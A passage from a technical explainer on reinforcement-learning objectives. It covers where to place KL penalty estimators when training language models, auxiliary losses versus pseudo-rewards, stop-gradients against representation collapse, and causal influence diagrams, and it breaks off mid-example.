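Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before the training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that the current model writes, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

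*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems that the penalty should reduce: language drift, over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code uses sampled responses to estimate the divergence.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, set the pattern of subtracting the KL estimate from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method that DeepSeek later used for its R1 model, adds a KL estimate to the loss instead. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the others in its group.

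The two methods also use different estimates. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token (a word or piece of a word), the three common ones are

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence on average when the current model wrote the responses. A single $k_1$ estimate can be negative, but $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. GRPO's designers chose $k_3$ for these reasons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning a category error in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, because a good estimate of a number need not have a useful gradient.

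The plain log-ratio $k_1$ shows why. The reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \ln \pi$, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. Used as a loss, $k_1$ therefore doesn't move the model towards the reference on average, and its gradient is the same for any reference model.

The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1 - r)\nabla\ln\pi$. The 1 again averages to zero, and the rest is

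$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$$

A designer who puts $k_3$ in the loss to penalize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ ends up penalizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)$ instead. Shah and colleagues note that this holds token by token, on text that the current model wrote. The first divergence is large when the model writes things that the reference model would rarely write, while the second is large when the model has stopped writing things that the reference model would.

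A choice between two tokens shows how much the placement matters. The model picks the first token with probability 0.8, and the reference model picks it with probability 0.5. The model's probability is the logistic function of a parameter $\phi$. When the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is positive, descent lowers $\phi$ and moves the model back towards the reference.

| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient with respect to $\phi$ | Direction of the update |
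|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.222 | Towards the reference |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | None |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.222 | Towards the reference |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | Towards the reference |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Away from the reference |
| $k_3$ in both | 0.222 | Towards the reference |

The true gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.222, but putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the model in the wrong direction. The model already picks the second token too rarely, and $k_3$ penalizes that token by 0.584, compared with 0.095 for the first, so a policy gradient makes the second token even less likely. $k_1$ instead gives the second token a bonus of 0.916, which corrects the imbalance.

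When the model is far from the reference, $k_3$ in the loss also behaves differently from the intended penalty. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply $\nabla\ln\pi$, which are $-\ln r$ for the true gradient and $1 - r$ for $k_3$. If the model gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, the factors are 6.8 and 1.0, so $k_3$ pulls the model back only weakly. If the probabilities are swapped, the factors are −6.8 and −899, and one rare token can dominate an update.

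### Credit for later divergence

Each token in a response changes what the model is likely to write next. Suppose the model opens a response with A half the time and B half the time, as the reference model does. After A, the two models assign the same probabilities. After B, the model makes the choice in the table, where its average divergence is 0.193.

A per-token loss has nothing to correct at the opening, where the model and the reference agree. It acts only on the token after B. A penalty in the reward also charges B for what follows it, which adds $0.25 \times 0.193 = 0.048$ to the gradient against opening with B. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the general rule. The gradient of the KL-penalised objective gives token $i$ the weight

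$$A_i - \beta\sum_{j\ge i}\ln\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

where $A_i$ is the credit from the task reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, $a_j$ is the $j$th token and $s_j$ is everything before it. A per-token loss leaves out every term with $j > i$, even when all the responses are fresh. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise traces the bias in such losses to the missing data term.

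The omission limits where a result of Liu and colleagues applies. They prove that $k_2$ in the loss has the same expected gradient as $k_1$ in the reward, but they treat the whole response as one action. If the code instead computes $k_2$ for each token and sums the results, each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio, and the opening B again receives no penalty.

Training code often takes several updates on responses that a slightly older model wrote, which adds a second bias. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study what weighting each form of the penalty then needs. Shah and colleagues credit them with a correction that multiplies each token's estimate by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. This ratio is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the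 model that wrote it. On fresh data the ratio equals 1, but its gradient still restores the missing term for the token's own choice, though not the penalty for later tokens. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit the ratio, whereas a penalty in the reward gets it from PPO, the policy-gradient method that InstructGPT used.

These arguments favour the reward channel, but GRPO complicates the choice. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that, when answers are simply right or wrong, this makes training maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, the chance of a right answer. GRPO also divides any KL penalty inside the reward by the standard deviation, so the penalty's strength varies from prompt to prompt.

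The distortion is easiest to see when every response in a group is correct. With a penalty weight of 0.01, four correct responses whose log-ratios total 1, 2, 3 and 4 get rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Normalisation turns these into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which are as large as the scores that usually separate right answers from wrong ones. A weight of 0.001 would give the same four numbers because normalisation cancels the weight, so the designer can't use it to control the penalty's strength when every response earns the same task reward.

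Yao and colleagues therefore compute GRPO's scores from the task reward alone, then subtract from each token's score the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. The score still accounts for later divergence, but the penalty does not affect the normalisation. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, the method improved pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in sixteen attempts. It also kept entropy higher and drift lower than the usual penalties in the loss did.

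### What the KL comparisons found

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They scored each response relative to the others for the same prompt but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion doesn't affect the results.

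With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every weight. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four weights and Qwen at some of them. Where training stayed stable, the scores resembled those of a run with no penalty, as expected if the term's average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term's noise caused the instability.

The two common choices, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, both trained stably, but $k_1$ in the reward led to higher scores. At weight 0.05, Qwen's relative advantage over training with $k_3$ in the loss was on average 6 per cent on two mathematics tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. In a shorter run with Qwen at weight 0.1, adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss also beat $k_3$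 in the loss alone. This supports the gradient explanation, because the set-ups that did better all have the correct expected gradient but differ in other ways.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The comparison uses the same weight in both set-ups, but they penalise different divergences, so that weight doesn't impose the same constraint in each. Lower weights did better in both, so some of the gap may come from how strongly each penalty constrained the model. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)$ during training and found that neither directly explained the difference in scores.

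A designer may also do better with no penalty. In a test on code reasoning with Qwen3-4B, the run without one scored highest. The penalty was more useful when Shah and colleagues used stale responses, written by a model that lagged well behind the one being trained. Runs without a penalty became unstable, and either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised them.

### Prediction error

A KL penalty is meant partly to make the learner avoid choices that lead to large penalties later, because the designer cares about the whole response. A learner can also steer toward or away from prediction error, but whether that is useful depends on whether the error is rewarded or penalized and on what the designer wants the signal to do.

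The older work used prediction error both as a reward and as a penalty. Pathak and colleagues, and later Burda and colleagues, rewarded their agents for it. Robust Predictable Control, a 2021 method by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, trains a policy together with a model that predicts the agent's next internal description of its surroundings. It penalizes the agent for information in its observations that the model failed to predict, so the policy learns to avoid states where the model is inaccurate.

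In the two-room example, the designer wanted better features, so avoiding unpredictable places was gaming. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted policies that need little information from their sensors, so choosing predictable places is a legitimate way to lower the penalty. The designer must still weight the penalty carefully, because a large enough one would make the agent give up the task for predictability.

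Prediction error has a different weakness as a loss, since the target may not teach anything useful. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with hidden automata, small machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. The agent sees the symbols and chooses about half of them, while the environment draws the rest at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for instance, the machine must end having read an even number of 1s, so the agent has to keep count. A probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal features, then tests whether the agent has kept track of the state. Its score is its accuracy beyond that of always guessing the most common state.

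One auxiliary head predicted the symbol emitted at the current step. On parity and a three-state counter, this loss gave no benefit and could lower the reward. About half of the symbols the head had to predict were the environment's random draws, which carry no information about the machine's state.

Allchin then gave the agent an extra symbol at each step, which revealed the machine's state some of the time and was noise otherwise, and trained a head to predict the symbol in advance. On a counter with five states, a symbol that was informative 10 per cent of the time was enough for the agent to reach 93 per cent of the best possible success rate, with a probe score of 0.47. Most of that came from seeing the symbols, since an agent that saw them but was trained without the prediction loss reached 90 per cent and 0.38. The loss helped more on episodes longer than any in training, where it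 raised the success rate from 61 to 80 per cent of the best possible.

When the extra symbol was pure noise, the probe score was 0.14. Allchin attributes this score to the task reward alone. A loss on an unpredictable target wastes some of the network's training.

### Auxiliary tasks that involve control

An auxiliary task can be its own reinforcement-learning problem, with a *pseudo-reward* that the designer invents. Jaderberg and colleagues built the UNREAL agent around this idea in 2016. They divided the agent's view into a grid and, for each cell, trained a separate head to estimate which actions would change that cell's pixels the most. They also trained agents with a separate policy for activating each unit in one of the network's hidden layers.

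Each head learns by Q-learning, which estimates the return that will follow each action. For pseudo-reward $c$, the loss is

$$L^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R^{(c)} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q^{(c)}(s',a';\theta^-) - Q^{(c)}(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $R^{(c)}$ is the pseudo-reward that the agent collected over $n$ steps, $s'$ is the situation it then reached, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters. The pseudo-reward is a reward for the head, which learns what actions would raise it. The agent never follows the head's advice. Its acting policy shares the trunk and learns from the task reward, so for that policy the pseudo-reward is an auxiliary loss.

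This arrangement makes a strange pseudo-reward tolerable. An agent that acted to activate its own hidden units would have a reason to seek out whatever sight made them fire, much as a curious agent seeks out the television. UNREAL only has to learn what would make them fire. Jaderberg and colleagues hoped that this knowledge would carry over. In their example, a baby that tries to see as much red as possible must learn to pick things up, move around and get its parents' attention, skills that also help with other goals.

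The loss channel also let them choose the training data freely. Another head predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards were rare, they replayed past experience so that half the examples contained a reward. The acting policy and the value estimate never trained on this skewed sample, so it changed the shared features without biasing the policy or the estimate.

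On a set of 3D mazes, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for plain A3C, and learned about ten times faster. UNREAL adds pixel control, reward prediction and extra training of the value head on replayed experience to A3C, so these figures don't isolate the effect of pixel control.

Scheduled Auxiliary Control (Riedmiller et al., 2018) uses its auxiliary policies to choose actions. It trains a policy for each of several simple pseudo-rewards, such as one for moving an object, and a scheduler selects one policy to control the agent for a period of time. All the policies learn from all the recorded experience, each according to its own reward. A robot that would never stack two blocks by chance may do so after practising moving them, and the policy for the main task can learn from the recording.

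The main policy isn't rewarded for the pseudo-rewards, so a badly chosen one doesn't become part of its goal, but it can still make the robot waste time or break things during training. Adding the same pseudo-reward to the main reward would cause the same problems during training, and the final policy would also keep pursuing it.

### Losses and rewards on the same task

Few studies have compared the two kinds of auxiliary signal in one environment. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) simulated a standard animal-research test in which a mouse must find a platform hidden in cloudy water. Their agent could turn or move forward in a square arena, with one small poster on a wall to navigate by. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the platform within 200 steps.

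Some agents had an auxiliary loss for predicting a number, such as the distance to the platform, or a category, such as which wall they faced. Others had an auxiliary reward, such as up to 0.0015 per step for being near the platform or 0.01 for each new cell visited in a 5 by 5 grid. Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge that an agent with an auxiliary reward may not learn the best policy for the original task, so they kept these rewards small. An agent that hovered beside the platform for a whole episode would collect less than 0.3, compared with 1 for reaching it. If the proximity reward were ten times larger, the agent could collect almost 3 by hovering and would have a reason to stay off the platform.

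The exploration bonus was the only signal that sped up early learning. It almost eliminated episodes in which the agent got stuck near its starting point. The categorical losses slowed early learning but led to better final policies. Agents trained without them often circled the arena until they hit the platform, while agents trained with them mostly learned to navigate by the poster. Most of the numerical losses made no significant difference.

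Both effects fit the gradient analysis. A reward can change where the agent goes before it has found anything, which is what an agent stuck at its starting point needs. A loss improves the features, which matters more once the agent has some experience of success. The agents' internal activity is also consistent with this account, since all the prediction losses strengthened features that tracked the direction the agent was facing, while the reward bonuses did not.

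The experiments were small, with ten agents for each signal and 16 units in each network layer. The prediction tasks also relied on correct answers from the simulator, which a real animal or robot wouldn't have. Agents without auxiliary signals also learned good policies when each update used twice as much experience, so there was an easy alternative to adding the signals.

Liu and Borisyuk also tested a popular shortcut for choosing an auxiliary loss, which is to check whether its gradient points in a similar direction to the task reward's gradient. The similarity was close to zero for nearly every auxiliary task and didn't predict which ones helped. The categorical losses improved the final policies despite having almost no similarity.

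Allchin's automata provide a newer comparison, in which a loss and a reward carried nearly the same information. The loss trained the network to predict the machine's true state. The reward paid for progress, using the known chance of success $\Phi(q)$ from each state $q$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(q_{t+1}) - \Phi(q_t)$$

On parity, the probe score was 0.28 with the loss and 0.30 with the reward; on the three-state counter, it was 0.36 and 0.35. With the same learning algorithm and no extra signal, parity scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.20, depending on how the algorithm assigned credit. A good reward can therefore train a network to represent its situation about as well as a loss applied directly to the representation.

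This reward is also hard to game because its terms cancel. An agent that moves to a state with higher $\Phi$ and back gains reward on the way there and loses it on the way back. Over an episode, the discounted total depends only on the first state, the last state and the length. The distance bonus in the water maze doesn't cancel this way, because the agent receives it again for every step it spends nearby.

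To use either of Allchin's signals, a designer must know the machine's true state or the chance of success from it, which is rare. Where that knowledge exists, a state-prediction loss is most useful on hard tasks. Compared with the task reward alone, it raised the success rate, measured as a percentage of the best possible, by 3 points on the three-state counter and by 43 points on an eleven-state one. Good features don't guarantee good behaviour, though. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, an agent trained without any auxiliary signal had a probe score of 0.62 but reached only 41 per cent of the best possible success rate.

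## Placing stop-gradients inside the network

The prediction losses in the water maze and in Allchin's automata compared the network's output with a target from outside the network, such as a distance or the machine's true state. Many auxiliary losses instead compare one of the network's outputs with another. Training can then lower the error either by improving the prediction or by moving the target towards the prediction. Moving the target is gaming, and it can happen without actions or an environment, so using fixed data doesn't prevent it.

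### What a stop-gradient removes

Suppose one network computes both a prediction $p$ and its target $t$, and the loss is $(p-t)^2$. The gradient with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla L = 2(p-t)\nabla p - 2(p-t)\nabla t$$

The part with $\nabla p$ moves the prediction towards the target, and the part with $\nabla t$ moves the target towards the prediction. Both belong to the loss term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L]$, so leaving out the data term doesn't stop the target from moving.

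The formula for a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, is

$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{sg}(x) = 0$$

Replacing $t$ with $\mathrm{sg}(t)$ removes the part of the gradient that moves the target. For a network that predicts its own next encoding, the code is

```
prediction = predict(encode(observation))
target     = stop_gradient(encode(next_observation))
loss       = mean((prediction - target)^2)
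```

In PyTorch, the stop-gradient operation is called `detach`. For any given parameters, the loss is the same with or without it, so a designer has to read the code or watch how training develops to find out whether it is there.

The target still changes when a stop-gradient is applied to it. The same weights encode both observations, so a step that improves the prediction also changes the next target as a side effect.

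### Value estimates that bend to fit earlier ones

In temporal-difference (TD) learning, a value head learns from its own later estimates instead of waiting for the episode to end. It compares its estimate for the current state, $V(s)$, with a target made of the next reward and its estimate for the next state. The difference is the TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

In the A-split example, from a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, every episode starts in state A. Half the time A leads to B, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise A leads to C, and the episode ends with a reward of 0. With no discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learner stores a separate number for each state, so it could represent the true values exactly, but those values don't minimise the squared TD error.

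| | A | B | C | Squared error leaving A | Squared error leaving B or C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Values with the lowest loss | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

With A at 1/2, an episode that passes through B has a total squared error of

$$(b - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + (1 - b)^2$$

where $b$ is the estimate for B. This is lowest at $b = 3/4$, and the same calculation for C gives 1/4. On reaching B, the agent finds out which way the split went, and no estimate for A could have anticipated that. The loss penalises the resulting jump anyway, so training shrinks it by lowering B, although the reward after B is always 1. The flour forecaster changed what customers did to suit its forecast. This learner changes its later estimates to suit its earlier one.

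A stop-gradient around the target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, solves the problem. The update becomes $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and it changes only the estimate for the state the agent is leaving. If B is at 3/4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the reward raises B to 0.775. Under the full gradient, the error on arrival from A, which is also 1/4, lowers B by the same amount and cancels the increase. With the stop-gradient, B converges to 1, C to 0 and A to their average. Such methods are called semi-gradient methods because they use only part of the gradient.

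Another possible repair is to average the error in each state before squaring it, which gives the Bellman error. The errors from the jumps to B and C then cancel out, and the true values have zero Bellman error. But an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error's gradient needs two independent samples of what follows each state, which usually requires a simulator. The repair also fails if A is really two states that look identical to the learner, one always leading to B and the other always to C. The learner's data would be the same as before, but the Bellman error would be lowest with B valued at 3/4 and C at 1/4.

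### The cost of a semi-gradient

The semi-gradient update isn't the gradient of any loss. In A-split, raising the estimate for B changes the update for A, but raising the estimate for A doesn't change the update for B. In a true gradient these two effects would be equal. The usual guarantees for gradient descent therefore don't apply.

Semi-gradient updates can diverge even with two states that share one parameter $w$. Let the estimated values of the first and second states be $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second with no reward, and the true value of both is 0. Suppose $w$ starts at 10, the step size is 0.1 and discounting is negligible. The target for the first state is 20, so the semi-gradient update raises $w$ to 11. This raises the target to 22, the next update raises $w$ to 12.1, and $w$ keeps growing without limit. The full gradient lowers $w$ to 9, then to 8.1, and on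 towards the correct value of 0.

The semi-gradient diverges here because the learner trains only on this one transition and never on transitions out of the second state, which would normally pull $w$ back down. Divergence is a risk when an estimator generalises across states, its targets contain estimates, and its data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. A linear estimator trained on data from the policy being evaluated does converge, but its squared error can be as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest possible, or 100 times when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

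Designers often accept these weaker guarantees because semi-gradient methods learn much faster than full-gradient ones. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) lists several families of algorithms for improving value learning. These include gradient-TD methods, which follow the true gradient of a modified error, and methods that minimise approximations of the Bellman error.

### Encodings that become constant

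Rewards anchor the estimates in A-split, so the full gradient can only distort them so far. A network that predicts its own encodings has no such anchor, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. In the methods they study, an encoder $\Phi$ turns each observation into features, and a predictor $P$ uses the current features to predict the next ones. The loss is

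$$\lVert P(\Phi(x_t)) - \Phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

An encoder that gives every observation the same features can bring this loss to zero while discarding all information about the world. This failure is called representation collapse.

A one-number encoder is enough to see it happen. Each observation $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and the next observation is the same three times in four. The encoder multiplies the observation by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the encoding by $p$. The average loss is then

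$$w^2(p^2 - p + 1)$$

The best predictor has $p = 0.5$, with a loss of $0.75w^2$. From $w = 1$, one full-gradient step of size 0.1 reduces $w$ to 0.85, and the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.54. The predictions are no better, since the predictor still gets the sign right three times in four. After twenty such steps, $w$ is about 0.04 and the loss is about 0.001.

With a stop-gradient on the next encoding, the gradient for $w$ is $2pw(p - 0.5)$. This is zero when $p = 0.5$, so training does not push the encoder to shrink. How $w$ changes depends on the predictor, as the table shows for a single step from $w = 1$.

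| Predictor | $w$ after a full-gradient step | $w$ after a step with a stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, $p = 0.5$ | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Too strong, $p = 0.7$ | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Too weak, $p = 0.3$ | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| None, $p = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Without a predictor, the encoder shrinks even with the stop-gradient in place. The stop-gradient only halves the speed.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found the same pattern in a large image network. Their method, SimSiam, makes two randomly altered versions of an image and encodes both with the same network. A small predictor learns to predict one encoding from the other, with a stop-gradient on the target encoding. They trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the labels. To measure what the network had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on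 its features.

| Set-up | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and trained predictor | 67.7 |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1 |
| Stop-gradient, no predictor | 0.1 |
| Stop-gradient, predictor left at random values | 1.5 |
| Stop-gradient, predictor's learning rate kept constant | 68.1 |

Guessing would score 0.1 per cent. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the outputs stopped varying from image to image, so the run with the best loss had learned nothing. With the random predictor, the loss stayed high instead, and Chen and He conclude that the predictor has to adapt to the encodings. They also explain that removing the predictor makes the stop-gradient ineffective. Their loss matches each version of the image to the other, so without a predictor its two halves add up to the same gradient as with no stop-gradient, at half the size.

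Removing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, from the projection and prediction layers cut accuracy to 34.6 per cent but didn't cause collapse. Batch sizes from 64 to 4,096 all worked reasonably well.

### When a stop-gradient is enough

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam works because it alternates between two problems, fitting the network to fixed targets and then updating the targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead attributes its success to part of the gradient that counteracts the outputs' drift towards a common centre.

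For reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the features keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training. They can rotate together, but features that start out different can't become the same. The proof requires the predictor to always be the best possible one for the current encoder, the target to have a stop-gradient, and the training steps to be infinitely small.

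In the one-number encoder, the stop-gradient makes the encoder's update proportional to the correlation between the predictor's errors and its inputs. For a best-fitting linear predictor, this correlation is zero, so the update doesn't make the encoding larger or smaller. If the predictor lags behind the encoder, some correlation remains, and the encoding may shrink.

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions on 100 randomly generated problems, with two features that started at right angles. The features stayed nearly at right angles when training used both the stop-gradient and the best predictor. They started to collapse when the researchers let gradients flow into the target, or kept the stop-gradient but added noise to the predictor.

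A trained predictor is never perfect, but it is usually much smaller than the encoder and can adapt faster. Results from BYOL, an earlier image method, suggest that this speed matters. BYOL takes its targets from a moving average of the encoder's past weights, and without that average its accuracy was 0.3 per cent. Chen and He note that BYOL later reached 66.9 per cent without the average when the predictor's learning rate was ten times higher.

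The guarantee also weakens with ordinary step sizes. Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse in their experiments, though the features still captured some of the problem's structure. Features can also stay distinct without becoming useful. In a three-state problem they constructed, training hardly improved on the random initial features. They got steady improvement by learning a second set of features that predicts backwards in time.

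### Preventing collapse with a regulariser

A designer can also let gradients reach the target and make collapse expensive. In the one-number example, we could add a penalty of $\lambda(w^2 - 1)^2$ for encodings whose spread differs from 1. With the best predictor, the total loss is

$$0.75w^2 + \lambda(w^2 - 1)^2$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is lowest at $w = 0.79$, so the encoder shrinks somewhat but keeps its information. If $\lambda$ is 0.375 or less, it is lowest at $w = 0$ and the encoder collapses.

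In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use a more general penalty, which projects the encodings onto many directions and tests whether the values along each one follow the same bell curve. Constant encodings fail this test, as do encodings that vary along only a few directions. The method needs no stop-gradient and no second network to supply targets. A single weight balances prediction against the penalty, and Balestriero and LeCun report stable training on networks with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

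LeJEPA's best reported ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier is 79 per cent, but its network was much larger than SimSiam's, so this doesn't show that a regulariser beats a stop-gradient. More relevantly, LeJEPA's training loss correlated strongly with the accuracy of a classifier trained on its features, so with collapse ruled out, a lower loss again indicated better features.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for a fixed total variance, evenly spread encodings are best when the designer doesn't know which tasks will follow. Their proof for linear classifiers compares encodings that contain the same features at different scales, so it supports spreading features evenly but doesn't show which features to keep. An encoder trained to predict itself may still encode a ticking clock rather than a traffic light that changes at random, even if the agent's task depends on the light.

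### Honest losses that still do harm

An auxiliary loss can damage the main task without any gaming. The network may really be getting better at the auxiliary task, while the resulting changes to the shared trunk make the policy worse. This is called interference, and a stop-gradient on the target won't prevent it.

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one shared parameter $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, gradient descent on either loss increases $\theta$, so the auxiliary loss speeds up the main task. At $\theta = 5$, the gradients are $-10$ and $+10$. With equal weights they cancel, and training stops with a main loss of 25, although training on the main loss alone would have reached 0.

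Du and colleagues propose a test based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. At each step, the auxiliary gradient updates the trunk only if its cosine similarity to the main gradient isn't negative. The auxiliary head keeps learning either way. Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps this rule reaches a local minimum of the main loss, though it may take longer than training on the main loss alone.

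In one experiment, the main task was to read handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to read the same digits rotated by 135 degrees. The error on the main task was 2.11 per cent without the auxiliary loss, 2.50 per cent with it, and 2.37 per cent with the similarity test. The test removed about a third of the added error, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.12 to 0.19, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

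The effect was larger in a gridworld experiment. Du and colleagues trained a teacher in worlds with rewards of 5 and 10, then removed the 10s and trained a student in the altered worlds with an auxiliary loss for imitating the teacher. The teacher could still guide the student to some rewards, but in other places it led the student toward rewards that no longer existed. After 10,000 steps, a student that learned only from reward scored slightly above 1 point, and one that only imitated the teacher scored 0. A student trained on the sum of the two signals scored about 1, and one that also used the similarity test scored about 3.

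When the teacher was perfect, adding the signals worked better than using the test, because noisy gradients caused the test to discard useful signals from the teacher. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that similarity describes only the current step, so an auxiliary loss that hurts now could produce features that help later. They add that a similarity of exactly 1 isn't ideal, since the auxiliary loss then only makes the steps larger. These limits may help explain why similarity failed to predict which losses helped Liu and Borisyuk's water-maze agents.

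A stop-gradient between the trunk and the auxiliary head would end the interference, but it would also end the benefit, because the head could no longer improve the trunk's features. To tell interference from gaming, the designer can check whether the network has improved at what the auxiliary loss was meant to measure. If it hasn't, the network is gaming the loss. If it has, but it does worse on the main task than a network trained without the loss, the cause is interference.

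### Where to cut

A designer can place stop-gradients by listing every input of the loss and cutting the gradient at each one that training should not change to reduce the loss.

| Loss | What should move | What should not | Where to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | Estimate for the current state | Reward and estimate for the next state | Around the whole target |
| Self-prediction | Predictor and current encoding | Next encoding | After the encoder, on the next observation only |
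| Imitating a teacher | Student's action probabilities | Teacher's action probabilities | At the teacher's output |
| A head that only reports on the features | The head | The trunk | Between trunk and head |

It is easy to block too much of the gradient. If a designer also puts a stop-gradient on the current encoding in the self-prediction loss, the loss still trains the predictor but no longer trains the encoder. A correctly placed stop-gradient can also fail to prevent collapse, as in SimSiam without its predictor. A constant encoding has zero error with or without a stop-gradient, so the designer should track both the loss and how much the encodings vary.

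Some inputs must not change at all, even as a side effect of shared weights. A stop-gradient can't ensure that, but a frozen copy can. Designers use frozen copies for reward functions and for the networks that probes read. UNREAL's Q-learning loss uses a compromise, an older copy of the parameters that stays fixed between updates.

No stop-gradient can cut the influence that an agent has through its actions. The agent affects its next encoding by choosing what to look at, and that influence passes through the environment, outside the computation that the software differentiates. If the designer uses the error as a reward, the policy's update depends only on the error's value, which a stop-gradient leaves unchanged:

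$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sg}(L)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[L\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

In the two-room example, the penalty would push the agent towards the predictable room just as strongly if every input of the error had a stop-gradient. BYOL-Explore, the method that Tang and colleagues adapted for their large experiments, uses its self-prediction error to drive exploration. The stop-gradient helps to keep its encodings from collapsing, but the agent is still rewarded for going wherever the error is high.

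## Tracing and cutting influence through the environment

A stop-gradient can't cut the influence an agent has through its actions. A designer can trace that influence by drawing the routes from an action to the agent's score, and can then cut some of those routes by changing the score.

### Drawing a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses, a utility node for a quantity it optimises, and a chance node for anything else. An arrow from one node to another means changing the first can directly change the second. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows must not form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time gets a separate node for each time step.

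*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the system can't measure it directly and relies on a step count from a fitness tracker.

```
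physical activity --> step count ..> calorie recommendation --> fitness
physical activity --> fitness
```

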